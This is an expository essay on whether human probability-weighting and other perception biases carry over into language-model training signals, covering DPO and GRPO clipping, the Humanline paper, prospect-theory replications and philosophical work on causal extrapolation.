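# Whether human perception biases carry over into AI training signals, and what would count as proof

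## Background: how models learn from feedback, and what prospect theory says

A perception bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability. For example, people act as if a one-in-a-hundred chance were several times larger than it is, and when they compare two answers to a question, they often favour the longer, more familiar or more agreeable one. AI language models learn from a training signal, which is whatever determines during training which outputs become more or less likely. It can be labels, reward scores, or the shape of the formula that turns scores into changes in the model. Much of this signal comes from human judgement or is meant to imitate it, so a perception bias could carry over into the model.

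In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that the best-performing training methods already contain a well-known human distortion of probability, and that this helps to explain why those methods work. They then deliberately build the distortion into methods that need fewer resources, and report that these perform as well as the more resource-intensive ones. In the limitations section, they describe this match as "an empirical regularity as opposed to a formal guarantee". They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

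An empirical regularity is a pattern that has held in the cases observed but has not been proven to hold in others, while a formal guarantee is a theorem that covers every case meeting its assumptions. The Chicago Booth magazine article *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* repeats the caution that the results are an empirical regularity, and adds that the link to human psychology is only one possible explanation for them. These reservations are separate, because a proof that the cheap methods always match the costly ones might have nothing to do with how people perceive probability. Keeping them apart requires some understanding of how feedback training works and what prospect theory, the source of the distortion, claims.

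### From human choices to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text, developers use feedback to adjust these probabilities. The model being adjusted, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, is called the policy. Developers also keep a second copy of the model, called the reference model, and compare the two models' probabilities during training.

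*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then have it write two answers to the same prompt $x$ and ask a person to pick the better one, which gives a preference pair of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. From many such pairs they train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single number $r(x,y)$. This training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula allows for random errors but has no separate term for systematic ones, so if the people who label the data favour long answers, the reward model treats length as a sign of quality.

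In the last phase, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts from the reference model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on.

Models can learn from feedback without a person present. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses such a rule-based verifier as its only source of reward. In the instruction-following experiments of Liu and colleagues, a reward model called ArmoRM produced the scores used for all the preference pairs. Any influence of human perception on those experiments did not come from people judging the outputs one by one.

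Methods also differ in where the outputs come from. Online training uses fresh outputs sampled from the current policy, while offline training uses a fixed dataset from another source, such as another model or human writers. Chicago Booth compares online training to critiquing each dish a chef cooks, and offline training to giving the chef cookbooks. Online training tends to produce better results, but it is slow because the policy has to generate outputs and a scorer has to score them before each round of learning. In one timing comparison by Liu and colleagues, the online version of a method took over 12 times as long as the offline version. Training can also fall between the two. In their online runs for instruction-following, Liu and colleagues drew new samples only once every 32 training steps, because sampling at every step was slower and gave no better results. Their online run for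 mathematics sampled at every step.

### The DPO loss

A loss function is a number that training tries to make small. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common offline method, uses a loss that needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalized objective of the classic pipeline and solved it on paper. The best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales them to add up to one. Turned round, this means that the reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives, for a single preference pair,

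$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the preference pairs in the dataset. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The log-ratio $s(y_w)$ measures how much likelier the winning answer is under the policy than under the reference, and $s(y_l)$ does the same for the losing answer. The constant $\beta$ scales the gap between the two log-ratios, so with a smaller $\beta$ the policy must move further from the reference to predict a preference with the same confidence. The function $\sigma$ turns the scaled gap into a predicted probability that a person prefers the winner, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

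At the start the two copies are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training makes the winner 7.4 times more likely (a log-ratio of 2) and the loser 2.7 times less likely (a log-ratio of −1), the loss falls to 0.55 with $\beta = 0.1$. Training pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

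Liu and colleagues call the log-ratio the surprisal of an output, though "surprisal" usually means the negative logarithm of a single probability. They later use the log-ratio in place of the dollar amounts in prospect theory.

### The clipped objective of PPO and GRPO

The standard online methods descend from proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. Sampling takes a lot of computation, so taking several training steps on the same batch of samples is useful, but doing this naively often changes the policy so much that it breaks. PPO therefore limits how much changing the probability of any one sampled action can improve the training objective.

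Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, keeps the same limit. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each token $t$ of each answer $i$ contributes the term

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Training maximizes the average of these terms, first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers in the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. The advantage $A_i$ is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the correct answer has an advantage of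 +1.73 and the others −0.58. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the minimum selects the lower of the clipped and unclipped values. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed model $\pi_0$, usually the initial one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that drift.

PPO has the same clipped term but computes the advantage with a second large network, which GRPO does not use. Many recent users of GRPO also drop the KL term. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops it and uses a GRPO variant that sets the lower and upper clipping limits separately.

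*DeepSeekMath* uses the word "reference" for $\pi_0$, but Liu and colleagues use it for the recent policy in the denominator of $\rho$ and call $\pi_0$ the baseline. Their usage is more convenient because it gives the denominators in DPO and GRPO the same name.

An example shows what the clip does. A token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated the sample, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The advantage is either +1 or −1, the only values that occur in the instruction-following GRPO runs of Liu and colleagues, where each group has two answers.

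| Probability now | Ratio | Advantage | Value of the term | Remaining push on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | upwards |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.2 (clipped) | none |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | downwards |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.8 (clipped) | none |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | upwards |

Once PPO's clipped value applies, further changes in the ratio do not affect the objective, so the token's gradient is zero. This happens only when the token's probability has already moved in the direction its advantage favours. If it has moved the other way, the gradient still pushes it back at full strength, however far outside the range the ratio is. Liu and colleagues prove a connection between clipping and human perception only for the clipped component, and they acknowledge that the unclipped component still lets ratios outside the range affect training.

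Clipping can take effect only from the second update on the same samples. At the first update, the current policy is still the one that generated the samples, so every ratio is exactly 1 and there is nothing to clip. The main run of *DeepSeekMath*, which raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, updated the policy only once after each round of sampling. Clipping therefore played no part in GRPO's first success, unless the sampling and training software computed different probabilities for the same samples.

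Clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues compared versions of their training objective on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With neither clipping nor a penalty on drift, the average score was −0.39, lowered by a very poor result on one task. With clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the average was 0.82, while the best version with a drift penalty averaged 0.74. Clipping was meant to keep training stable, and its design did not draw on human perception.

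### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is a description, from behavioural economics, of how people choose between gambles. The older standard, expected utility theory, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, replace both factors. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what they own now, and they multiply these values by decision weights that differ from the probabilities. (The reference point is a level of outcome and has nothing to do, in the original theory, with a reference model.)

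If $d$ is the distance between an outcome and the reference point, the value function is

$$v = d^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a gain}, \qquad v = -\lambda\,d^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a loss}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ makes each additional dollar count slightly less than the last, and its median among the participants was 0.88. The factor $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, and its median of 2.25 means that a loss weighs more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

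Liu and colleagues begin with a gamble that pays \$100 with probability 80% and loses \$100 with probability 20%. Its expected value is \$60. At the median parameters, the gain is worth 57.5 units and the loss −129.5, so with undistorted probabilities the gamble is worth 20.1 units, the same as receiving about \$30 for certain. Loss aversion and the curvature of the value function thus halve the gamble's worth even without any misperception of probability.

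The distortion of probability is the job of the weighting function,

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\left(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

where $a$ is a probability and the weighting constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the distortion. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula returns $a$ unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman found a median of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a probability of 1% has a numerator of 0.060 and a denominator of 1.090, which gives 0.055: people act as if the chance were about 5.5%. A probability of 99% comes out at about 91%, and 50% at 42%. The curve is steep at both ends and flat in the middle, and it crosses the line of accurate perception at roughly one in three.

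The figures for 1% and 99% are best read as illustrations, because Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. A language model usually assigns a full answer a probability far below 1%.

With more than one possible gain, the function applies to cumulative probabilities. The decision weight of a gain is $\Omega$ of the chance of an outcome at least as good, minus $\Omega$ of the chance of a strictly better one. If the winning side of the gamble is split into a 60% chance of \$50 and a 20% chance of \$100, with the 20% chance of losing \$100 unchanged, the chance of winning at least \$100 is 0.2 and the chance of winning at least \$50 is 0.8. Since $\Omega(0.2) = 0.26$ and $\Omega(0.8) = 0.61$, the \$100 prize gets a weight of 0.26, above its probability of 0.20, and the \$50 prize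 gets 0.61 − 0.26 = 0.35, below its probability of 0.60.

Liu and colleagues use the same two prizes but assume perceived cumulative probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, which give weights of 0.3 and 0.5. The fitted formula shifts the weights in the same direction but reduces the moderate prize's weight considerably more.

The weights here depend more on rank than on rarity. If the \$50 prize also had a 20% chance, its weight would be $\Omega(0.4) - \Omega(0.2) = 0.11$, less than half that of the equally probable \$100. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst loss instead of the largest gain.

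The loss of \$100 has a weight of 0.26, using the constant for losses, so the weights of the three outcomes add up to about 0.87. Tversky and Kahneman note that the sum can be below or above 1 for gambles with both gains and losses, so decision weights are not, in general, a probability distribution that one could sample from. With these weights, the original gamble is worth a little under \$2, although its expected value is \$60.

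Ethayarajh, Muennighoff and three colleagues had already applied the value function to model training in 2024 with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which treats surprisal as the outcome. KTO left probabilities undistorted. *Humanline* adds the weighting function, on the stated assumption that its curve has the same shape for a language model's outputs as for sums of money.

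## What it means for a human bias to carry over

Even if people misjudge the probabilities of a model's outputs the way they misjudge gambles, as Liu and colleagues assume, a model trained on their feedback might not learn the error. A training method that imitates the error might also succeed for another reason. "Human bias in AI training" can mean any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

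| Claim | What would make it true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Label claim | The feedback data depart from a stated standard because the raters' judgement does | The raters' choices meet the standard |
| Inheritance claim | A reward model or policy has the bias because the feedback has it | The model's bias stays the same when researchers remove the bias from the feedback |
| Explanation claim | An existing training method works well because it encodes a human bias | The method works equally well when researchers replace the human-like part with one that resembles no human bias |
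| Design claim | Building a human bias into the loss function on purpose improves training | Fair comparisons show no gain over the original loss |

Whether labels are biased depends on the standard used to judge them. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that experts consider equally good, and pick the longer one 60% of the time. By the experts' standard, the raters have a bias of ten percentage points toward longer answers. But if longer answers serve readers better, the experts may be wrong to consider the answers equal.

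Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the longer answer 0.41 higher. The policy need not acquire the same bias, because developers can correct the score for length before using it. In that case, the label claim would be true but the inheritance claim about the policy would be false. The inheritance claim cannot be true if the label claim is false, because a model cannot get a bias from feedback that lacks it. Neither claim implies anything about performance, since a model that inherits a bias toward length may only become wordier.

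The explanation claim can hold even if no label is biased, because it concerns the method and not the data. It requires that the method contain something shaped like a human bias, and that this shape be what makes the method work. The proof by Liu and colleagues that clipping is a special case of a human distortion addresses only the first requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, most theories of explanation allow that a set of claims can be true, accurate and well supported and still explain nothing of interest. Henry Kyburg, Wesley Salmon and other philosophers used the example of salt that has been "hexed" with magical gestures. All hexed salt dissolves in water, but the hex doesn't explain why, because ordinary salt dissolves too. For a human-shaped loss, the counterpart of ordinary salt is a loss that restrains the policy just as strongly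 but has a shape unlike anything in human perception.

A gain in training is enough to establish the design claim, whatever caused the gain. The explanation claim does not imply the design claim, because existing methods may already contain as much of the distortion as is useful. When Liu and colleagues added their changes to online training, the results improved only slightly. They had expected this because, on their theory, online sampling already comes close to human perception.

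### Regularities and guarantees

The difference between an empirical regularity and a formal guarantee matters most when a new case contradicts the pattern. The case refutes the regularity, unless the claim was only that the pattern holds in a stated share of cases. If the pattern was correctly proved, the case must violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

Claiming a regularity is also a stronger claim than reporting a single success. The checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) distinguishes an existence proof, that at least one model behaved in a certain way at one time, from a generalizable claim. Even attributing a capacity or trait to a model counts as a generalizable claim. Liu and colleagues claim a regularity on the condition that the offline data is reasonably probable under the initial model. Training on the least probable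 quarter of their data gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

Every theorem about people depends on an assumed description of them. For example, Liu and colleagues prove that, under typical conditions, a certain rule for rejecting tokens is equivalent to sampling from the probabilities that people perceive. The proof covers every value of the weighting constant γ above 0 and up to 1, where 1 means no distortion, so it holds both for undistorted perception and for the distortion that Tversky and Kahneman measured. Only measurement can show which of these describes the people who read a model's answers.

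Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, similarly examine when researchers may transfer a causal effect from an experiment's population to another one. The researcher draws a diagram of causes and marks where the two populations might differ, then uses algebraic rules to determine whether the transfer is legitimate. The rules are provably correct, but the diagram rests on causal assumptions that observational data alone cannot supply. Pearl and Bareinboim add that researchers like to list threats to their conclusions publicly but keep their assumptions private, though Liu and colleagues stated theirs openly.

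### The chain of evidence

To show that a human bias has carried over from raters to a model, a researcher has to establish five things:

1. The bias exists in people, measured against a stated standard.
2. It operates in the judging task at hand, such as comparing two answers on a screen.
3. It is present in the signal, meaning the recorded choices or the scores derived from them.
4. Changing the bias in the signal, and nothing else, changes the model.
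5. The effect persists in new models and new data.

The design claim doesn't require the first three, because a researcher can change the loss function directly and observe the result. The inheritance claim requires at least the third and fourth. It also requires the first two if the bias is to count as a known regularity of human judgement rather than a quirk of one dataset.

Applying findings about people in general to raters at work is an extrapolation. The philosopher Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) examines such inferences, in which researchers study one population and draw conclusions about another that probably differs in relevant ways. Steel criticizes "simple induction", which carries a finding over by default unless someone knows a reason against it. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* points out that this rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where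 researchers know least. Applying the curve measured for money to text comes close to simple induction. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers have validated prospect theory outside money, which is some support, though not for this task.

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. The values of the variables may differ, for instance if raters face far smaller probabilities than gamblers do. The parameters may differ. If γ were 0.9 for text instead of 0.61, people would treat a 1% chance as about 1.6% instead of 5.5%. The causal structure may also differ, for instance if a rater who reads two finished answers never forms any impression of how probable they were, which would leave no impression to distort. Correcting for different values or parameters helps only if the causal structure is the same. Khosrowi uses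 the term "extrapolation based on hope" for assuming this without evidence.

Checking whether the two populations are similar runs into a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Knowing that they are alike in the relevant respects seems to require the facts about the target that the extrapolation was meant to provide. Steel proposes comparing only selected stages of the causal process. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically run the experiment on humans. Researchers instead compared how the three species break the toxin down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified it very effectively while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to its effect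 on humans. The most informative stage to compare is a late one through which every effect must pass, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there.

The recorded label is a bottleneck in feedback training. A rater's thinking can influence the model only through that label, so a bias that leaves no trace in the labels cannot reach the model through the raters. A researcher can therefore test for inheritance without a full theory of the rater's psychology, but the test does not identify that psychology. In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, Russo (2009) objects that several mechanisms can produce the same probability distribution. For example, raters who choose the longer answer 60% of the time may be skimming, or they may take length as a sign of effort, and the labels would look the same.

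In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) rejects the procedure of establishing a claim in one population and then asking how widely it holds. He recommends starting with a hypothesis about the target and asking what evidence would support it. His advice is easier to follow here than in toxicology, because researchers can pay raters to take part in an experiment. Liu and colleagues are right that nobody can measure perceived probabilities over a whole vocabulary of tokens, but a study with a handful of possible answers would test the assumption that matters most.

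The fourth step calls for an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys an influential view that causes are things we can manipulate to change their effects. In the example of the longer answers, a researcher would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs. One copy gets the original labels. For the other, the researcher reverses a random one in six of the choices that favoured the longer answer, which lowers the share favouring it from 60% to 50%. If the reward model's preference for length falls from 0.41 to about zero, the labels caused that preference. A third copy, trained with the share raised to 70%, should end up near 0.85. A correlation between biased raters and biased models would not be enough, because both might reflect habits of the wider culture.

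Claiming that a bias persists also means extrapolating from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of instances would be. He looked for a simple component that attends to the previous token in nine random seeds of each of four small models. Across seeds, it emerged at about the same point in training, but its position in the network varied considerably more. A researcher who claims that a bias persists should therefore say whether the models share a test score or an internal cause. Even the score may depend on the prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that many findings hold only for one exact wording, and lists prompts, tasks, model families and versions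 as separate dimensions to test.

Khosrowi's distinction between attributive and predictive extrapolation shows why the inheritance and design claims require different work. In attribution, researchers start from an effect that has already occurred, such as a model's preference for length, and look for its cause. In prediction, they try to establish what an intervention would do in a target population where nobody has yet tried it. Khosrowi's example is the distribution of bed nets against malaria. Where nobody has handed out nets, existing data cannot show whether people would hang them over their beds or fish with them. Likewise, data on existing models cannot show how a loss function would work on a new task where nobody has tried it. Machine learning researchers can at least run the experiment if they have enough computing power.

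### Resemblance, and bias in the statistical sense

A model can show the same bias as people without having acquired it from them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. A control prompt asks what level of resources to allocate, and the treatment prompt first asks whether the level should exceed 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score shows that the model shifts in the same direction as people do, but not why it shifts. The model might give higher numbers after seeing 74% because, in ordinary text, a number in a question is often a good clue to the answer.

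A human bias can also carry over without making the model behave much like the raters. If raters overlook errors in long answers, the model may learn to write long answers with errors in them. The raters' inattention would then have caused a fault in the model's writing. Researchers who test the model only for human-like behaviour would miss this kind of carry-over.

In statistics, "bias" means the difference between an estimate's average value and the true quantity. Pearl and Bareinboim use this sense when they write of unbiased estimates. A survey that correctly estimates that raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time is statistically unbiased, although it records a human bias. Clipping, by contrast, can create statistical bias even when no human is involved. Suppose a policy used to generate one of two tokens with equal probability and now generates the first with probability 0.9.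 The first token earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, so the expected reward is now 0.9. Weighting the old samples by their probability ratios counts the first token 1.8 times and gives the correct average of 0.9. Clipping the ratio at 1.2 lowers the average to 0.6, a bias of −0.3. Whether this error also resembles human perception is a separate question.

### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose a model has an anchoring score of 0.20 before it has received any feedback. The feedback cannot have caused this part of the bias, so the inheritance claim is false for it, though human bias may still have reached the model through the human-written text used in pretraining. Suppose the score then rises to 0.35 after feedback training. If a second run, with labels from which researchers have removed all anchoring, reaches 0.34, the raters' anchoring contributed almost nothing to the increase,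 and something else in that stage of training brought out the tendency. For this reason, Itzhak and colleagues separate three possible causes: pretraining, the finetuning data and random variation between runs.

If a loss function has the shape of a bias that none of the raters has, the label claim is false, because the labels have no rater bias to inherit. The design claim may still be true, because the loss can improve training by keeping the policy stable or by ignoring unhelpful data. A human-centred explanation of the gain depends on whose perception it refers to. Liu and colleagues aim to maximize the utility of the humans for whom a model writes, who need not be the people who label its training data. The explanation therefore remains possible if the eventual users distort probabilities, even though the raters do not, but it fails if the users do not distort them either, however well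 the loss performs.

**A human-shaped loss can help even when a program, rather than a person, judges the answers.** In a mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues, rewards depended only on format and correctness. The humanline variant of GRPO let them sample new answers 64 times less often without losing accuracy, while ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on the same schedule. This supports the design claim for one small model and one set of problems. It cannot support the label or inheritance claim, because no person supplied any labels. It is also a problem for the explanation claim, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how anyone perceives it. Liu and colleagues concede that human utility seems irrelevant here and suggest that the bias may help because the reasoning is still expressed in human language, but they did not test this. Perception could still matter where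 people do judge the answers, but the gain in mathematics would then need a separate explanation, whereas a purely technical benefit of the loss could explain the gains in both settings.

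## How far the human regularity reaches

Liu and colleagues' explanation of why training works depends on how widely prospect theory applies to people. Economists and psychologists have tested probability weighting for more than four decades, mostly using gambles with stated odds. Language model users, however, read answers that come without stated odds.

### Choices between gambles

Tversky and Kahneman based their estimates on 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, none of whom had special training in decision theory. On a typical trial, a computer showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of \$150 and a 75% chance of \$50, along with its expected value and seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down the sure amount the student considered as good as the gamble. The main analysis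 used 56 gambles, half with gains and half with losses, at probabilities from 1% to 99%.

The median student valued a 5% chance of \$100 at \$14, nearly three times its expected value, and a 95% chance at only \$78. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full "fourfold pattern" of taking risks on unlikely gains and likely losses, and playing safe with likely gains and unlikely losses. Individual answers were noisy. When the students valued the same gamble again in a later session, the two sets of values correlated at only 0.55 on average.

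The formula fits worst at the extremes. Dividing the subjective value of the sure amount by that of the prize gives the weight a student placed on the probability. With the median exponent of 0.88, the same 1% chance gets four different weights:

| A 1% chance of | Median sure equivalent | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| winning \$200 | \$10 | 7.2% |
| winning \$400 | \$12 | 4.6% |
| losing \$200 | −\$3 | 2.5% |
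| losing \$400 | −\$14 | 5.2% |

The fitted curves allow only two values here, 5.5% for gains and 4.0% for losses. With so few respondents, some of the scatter must be chance. But Tversky and Kahneman thought their model "unlikely to be accurate in detail". They suspected that the weights depend on how a gamble is worded and on the number, spacing and size of its outcomes.

People overweight small probabilities even when the stakes are high, so carelessness over small stakes doesn't explain the bias. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

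The general pattern has also held up in much larger samples. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the 20 choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. Kahneman and Tversky drew their conclusions from contrasts between pairs of problems, and 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated in the pooled data. The contrasts that test the overweighting of small probabilities replicated in every country. However, 77% of the effects on single problems were smaller than in 1979. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices, but that figure includes the 44% that expected utility theory explains equally well.

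This replication shows that most people choose in the direction the theory predicts. It does not re-estimate the weighting constant γ, and a curve much closer to a straight line than the 1992 curve could produce the same majorities.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset, and paid participants according to one of their choices. They had a neural network learn the weighting function that best predicted the choices, without assuming a formula for it, and tested its predictions on problems it had not seen. The learned function still overweighted low probabilities, but much less than is usual in applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to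 their wider range of problems.

Distorting probabilities also added little predictive power. A model that distorted only the payoffs picked the option most people preferred in 81.4% of the problems, and distorting probabilities as well raised this to 82.3%. An unrestricted network, which could let the value of one gamble depend on the other, reached 84.8%. The cumulative form of prospect theory, which Liu and colleagues use, did better than the older form on small datasets but slightly worse on the full one.

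The best interpretable model was 84.2% accurate, almost matching the unrestricted network. It combines two weighting curves: a straight line with no distortion and a curve that overweights low probabilities. The mixture depends mainly on each problem's worst possible outcome and number of losses, so a 5% chance may be weighted at close to 5% in one choice and well above it in another. If judgements of text work the same way, no single γ will describe them.

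These curves also describe averages. In *choices13k*, the public release of the data, each choice rate is averaged over participants, who each made five choices per problem. If four people in five treat a 1% chance as 1% and the fifth treats it as 11%, the average is 3%, which describes none of them. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixed model to individual participants, it still predicted those participants' choices somewhat better than prospect theory did.

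He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 models of risky choice on existing datasets and saw little consensus about which is best. There is therefore only weak evidence for any one curve describing how people weight probabilities, although there is strong evidence that they overweight small stated ones.

### Odds learned from experience

In all these experiments people could read the odds. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) compared such people with others who had to discover the odds themselves. The second group could click on two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. Each click showed a payoff drawn from the gamble behind that button. People who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were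 less likely than they were. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap.

In a later meta-analysis, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) found that small samples were the main cause of the gap. People stop clicking early, and many never see the rare outcome. Some of the gap remained even when there was almost no sampling error.

A chatbot that invents a source in 5% of its answers shows how this could affect users. If the company publishes that rate and the fitted curve for losses applies, readers will treat it as about 11%. Users who learn the rate by reading ten answers will have very different impressions:

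| Invented sources among ten answers | Share of users | Rate the user has seen | That rate after the fitted distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| one | 31.5% | 10% | 17% |
| two or more | 8.6% | 20% or more | 26% or more |

Six users in ten have never seen an invented source, and the weighting function maps a probability of zero to zero. Most users therefore underestimate the problem, even though the rate they have seen averages exactly 5% across all users. Reading more answers helps with common faults but much less with rare ones. Someone who has read a thousand answers can estimate a 5% error rate well, but still has a 37% chance of never having seen a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers.

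People who use a model day to day are closer to the clickers than to the readers. Liu and colleagues seem to agree, since they write that perceived probabilities might reflect "exposure to either the current policy or the previous one". But the curve they adopt comes from people who read the odds. If experienced users give rare outputs too little weight, their γ would be above 1. At a γ of 1.3, for instance, the formula turns 5% into 2.1%. The proof that connects the paper's rejection rule to human perception covers γ only up to 1, so it would not apply to these users.

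If small samples are the entire cause, each user's impression is instead an undistorted but incomplete sample of what the model produces, and the average over many users matches the model's actual distribution. Ordinary online sampling already imitates this without a weighting function.

### The dispute over causes

Researchers also disagree about why people weight stated probabilities as they do. In the traditional reading of prospect theory, the weighting curve is a fairly stable part of a person's attitude to risk. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, instead start from the idea in neuroscience that the brain has limited precision and uses most of it on the values it expects to meet. Someone who has recently seen mostly small probabilities should then distinguish 2% from 4% better than 50% from 60%. In their experiments, people's valuations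 did respond more strongly to changes in probability within the range they had come to expect. On this account, the shape of the curve depends on which probabilities a person has recently seen.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, questions whether risk is involved at all. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one task, 10 boxes hold \$25 and 90 are empty. In the lottery version, the participant receives the contents of one randomly chosen box, so they have a 10% chance of getting \$25. In the "mirror" version, the participant receives the total divided by 100, so they get \$2.50 for certain. The mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than \$2.50 is a mistake.

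The 184 people Oprea recruited online for his main experiment made the same kinds of error in both versions. Across the tasks, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who made larger errors in the mirrors also tended to make larger errors in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants behaved as a theory of risk preferences would predict, showing the pattern in the lotteries alone. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call probability weighting is a mistake people make when a value is hard to work out. In a further experiment, changing the method for eliciting valuations shifted them about four times as much as removing the risk did, which makes it hard to estimate a stable γ from such data.

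The main objection is that participants may not have understood the task. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. They attribute the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to this group, which also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies.

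Confusion can produce something that looks like probability weighting. Suppose 80% of participants value a mirror correctly and the rest pick a number at random between \$0 and \$25. The average valuation of the 10% mirror is \$4.50 instead of \$2.50, and that of the 90% mirror is \$20.50 instead of \$22.50. Small shares look overweighted and large ones underweighted, even though no participant's perception of them is distorted.

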